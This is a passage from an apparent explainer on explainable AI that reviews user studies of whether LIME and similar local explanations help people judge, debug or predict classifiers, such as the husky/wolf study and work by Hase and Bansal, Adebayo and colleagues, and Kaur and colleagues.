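Some experts think thorough testing matters more than either type of explanation. Innani and colleagues cite a European Society for Medical Oncology panel of 37 experts that considered accuracy and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues themselves want stronger evidence from explanations for high-risk uses, such as predicting a patient's response to treatment, than for outputs a pathologist can inspect directly.

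A bank with 20 columns of loan data can train an additive model alongside its black box and compare their accuracy on held-out applicants. If the difference is small, the bank has little reason to keep the black box. For tissue slides, the nearest equivalent is a concept-bottleneck model, which predicts concepts that pathologists recognise, such as necrosis, and derives the diagnosis from them. If the designers leave out a concept that matters, the diagnosis may be less accurate.

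## What people conclude about a model from a few explanations

A LIME explanation supports only a narrow claim about a model, for example that hiding the snow in one photograph would lower the probability of "wolf". Readers may conclude something broader, such as that the model recognises wolves by snow. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on their assumptions about other photographs. Researchers have studied such conclusions by showing people a few explanations and asking them to judge the model, find its flaws or predict its outputs.

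### The husky and wolf study

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training images so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the bottom of the picture had snow or a light background and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

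Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

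| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is too large to be due to chance. The fall in trust is less certain, because Ribeiro and colleagues give only the totals. If seven students lost trust and nobody gained it, a change this lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time, compared with 9% if ten lost trust and three gained it.

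The study shows that LIME can help people find a flaw, but this flaw was unusually easy to find. The classifier relied on snow for all its predictions, so almost any explanation could reveal it. Snow is also easy to see and obviously irrelevant to the species, and the classifier had no second flaw to distract the students. The two errors also suggested that snow was the problem, and 12 students had named it before they saw any explanation. If all ten images had been typical, the classifier would have made no mistakes, and the students would have had less reason to doubt it.

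The study also had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow only because they looked at the images a second time. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing its serious problems, so a second look may not have helped much. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped them recognise a bad classifier or made them more suspicious of any classifier.

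### Predicting a model's outputs

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods, including LIME, help people do this. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They used one neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

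In the first type of test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. In the second type, they saw one input with the model's prediction and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Half of the model's predictions for the original inputs were wrong, so participants could not do well by guessing the true answer.

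| | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME clearly improved accuracy on the census data, but its result for film reviews is inconclusive. Participants again saw everything twice, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Practice probably does not explain all of it, because accuracy on the census data rose by only 0.3 to 5.3 points with the other four methods. But the researchers tested ten combinations of method and dataset. If none had an effect, there would still be roughly a 13% chance of at least one result this strong.

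These figures combine both types of test. The first type is closer to judging a whole model, since participants had to apply what they learned from 16 examples to new inputs. In that test, accuracy with LIME rose by 5.7 points across the two datasets, with an interval from −3.4 to +14.8, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped people generalise. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it difficult to remember what they had learned. Hase and Bansal say LIME's results might have been better if they had chosen the examples with a method like SP-LIME.

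One sentence from the film reviews shows how a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, all with weights below 0.04, and a baseline of 0.91. A reader could conclude that no small edit would change the prediction. But when the researchers replaced three of the listed words, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", the prediction became negative. LIME had only deleted words, so its weights did not measure how the model would respond to "devoid". After seeing explanations from the various methods, participants got this item right in only 7 of 13 responses.

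### Flaws that the reader does not expect

Nobody told the students in the husky study about the snow, but the two errors were a clue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much such prior knowledge matters. They trained image classifiers to rely on one of three irrelevant signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the signal to an image made these models switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

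In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant signals but not the other. They tested two local methods: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to make a heatmap, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. They also tested TCAV, the global method that scores concepts, but not LIME. The table shows the median ratings.

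| | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps rated the flawed model one point lower than the normal one, but its median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and TCAV, which requires the user to name the concept beforehand. Influence functions lowered the ratings of the normal and flawed models equally. The husky study could not rule out this possibility, that explanations make people more suspicious without helping them tell good models from bad.

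Adebayo and colleagues also scored how closely the heatmaps matched particular areas of the image, with 1 meaning identical. On X-rays of hands, SmoothGrad's heatmaps scored 0.66 for the position of the hospital tag when the model relied on the tag, and 0.53 when a normal model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. For a model that relied on the blurred background, the heatmaps scored only 0.20 for the blurred area.

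LIME might do better with a tag that the model ignores, because hiding the tag leaves the output unchanged. But the tag would need its own superpixel to stand out clearly. When Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on images with a tag, the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the images. An explanation of an X-ray without a tag would also not show whether the model uses tags.

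### Confidence and understanding

People may also think they understand a model better than they do. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. The non-technical users among them tried to work out a model's overall behaviour from local SHAP explanations. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know how something works until they have to explain it. The finding is about confidence and does not show how much the participants had got wrong, and the study did not test LIME.

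Hase and Bansal tested how accurately people predicted a model's output, and asked them to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model made its prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, even though it barely changed participants' accuracy on film reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly.

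Data scientists can be overconfident too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. Each participant used either SHAP or a GAM, with both global and local explanations. The researchers left out LIME because it provides only local explanations. They built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 questioned the jump, and one wrote that the explanation clearly showed the jump and that it made sense. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

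They were more cautious with only local explanations. When asked to suggest improvements to the model from explanations of 20 misclassified people, 8 of the 11 recognised that they could not do this effectively.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately describe what the scores in the local explanations meant, and 55% did not understand them at all. LIME's coefficients may be easier to read than these scores, because for a classifier they are changes in probability. Everyone also saw global charts, so the survey cannot show how people would judge a model from local explanations alone.

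Even an exact description of a model may not prevent such mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study in which people struggled to spot errors made by linear models that predicted house prices, although they could see the models' coefficients.

Readers can also blame a model for LIME's errors. If two similar loan applicants get different explanations, the model may treat them differently, or LIME may have drawn different random samples. Knab and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell which. Running LIME again on the same applicant would help. The model's outputs normally stay the same, so any change in the explanation would come from LIME.

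### When a few explanations are enough

A few explanations helped people judge a whole model when its flaw affected many inputs and they could recognise it as a flaw, as with the reliance on snow. Seeing irrelevant words in explanations also helped Mechanical Turk workers choose between two newsgroup classifiers, though that is easier than judging one. People did worse when they did not know what to look for, or when they could persuade themselves that a strange result made sense, as with the jump at age 38.

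Explanations also give better reasons to distrust a model than to trust it. One explanation that highlights snow is a good reason to doubt a wolf classifier, but ten sensible explanations may be little reason to trust it. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and a reader checks ten randomly chosen explanations of a model's predictions and finds no sign of a flaw. The table shows how likely the model still is to be flawed, assuming the reader would recognise the flaw in the explanation of any affected input.

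| Share of inputs the flaw affects | Chance that the model is flawed, before | After ten clean explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | 20% | 18% |

Ten explanations that show no problem almost rule out a common flaw in the model, but they are very weak evidence against a rare one. They are even less reassuring if the reader can miss a clearly visible flaw, as most of the 11 data scientists did.

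None of the 2025 and 2026 user studies in the previous section tested whether people can judge a whole model from a few LIME explanations. Hase and Bansal's test with 32 students is still the most direct evidence among the studies discussed here, though its margins of error are wide.

A reader can check a conclusion about a model by running the model on new inputs, without generating more explanations. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test it on new photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow. Ribeiro and colleagues described their classifier's overall behaviour from its predictions on 60 further images. That takes 60 model calls, while LIME uses 1,000 by default to explain a single image.
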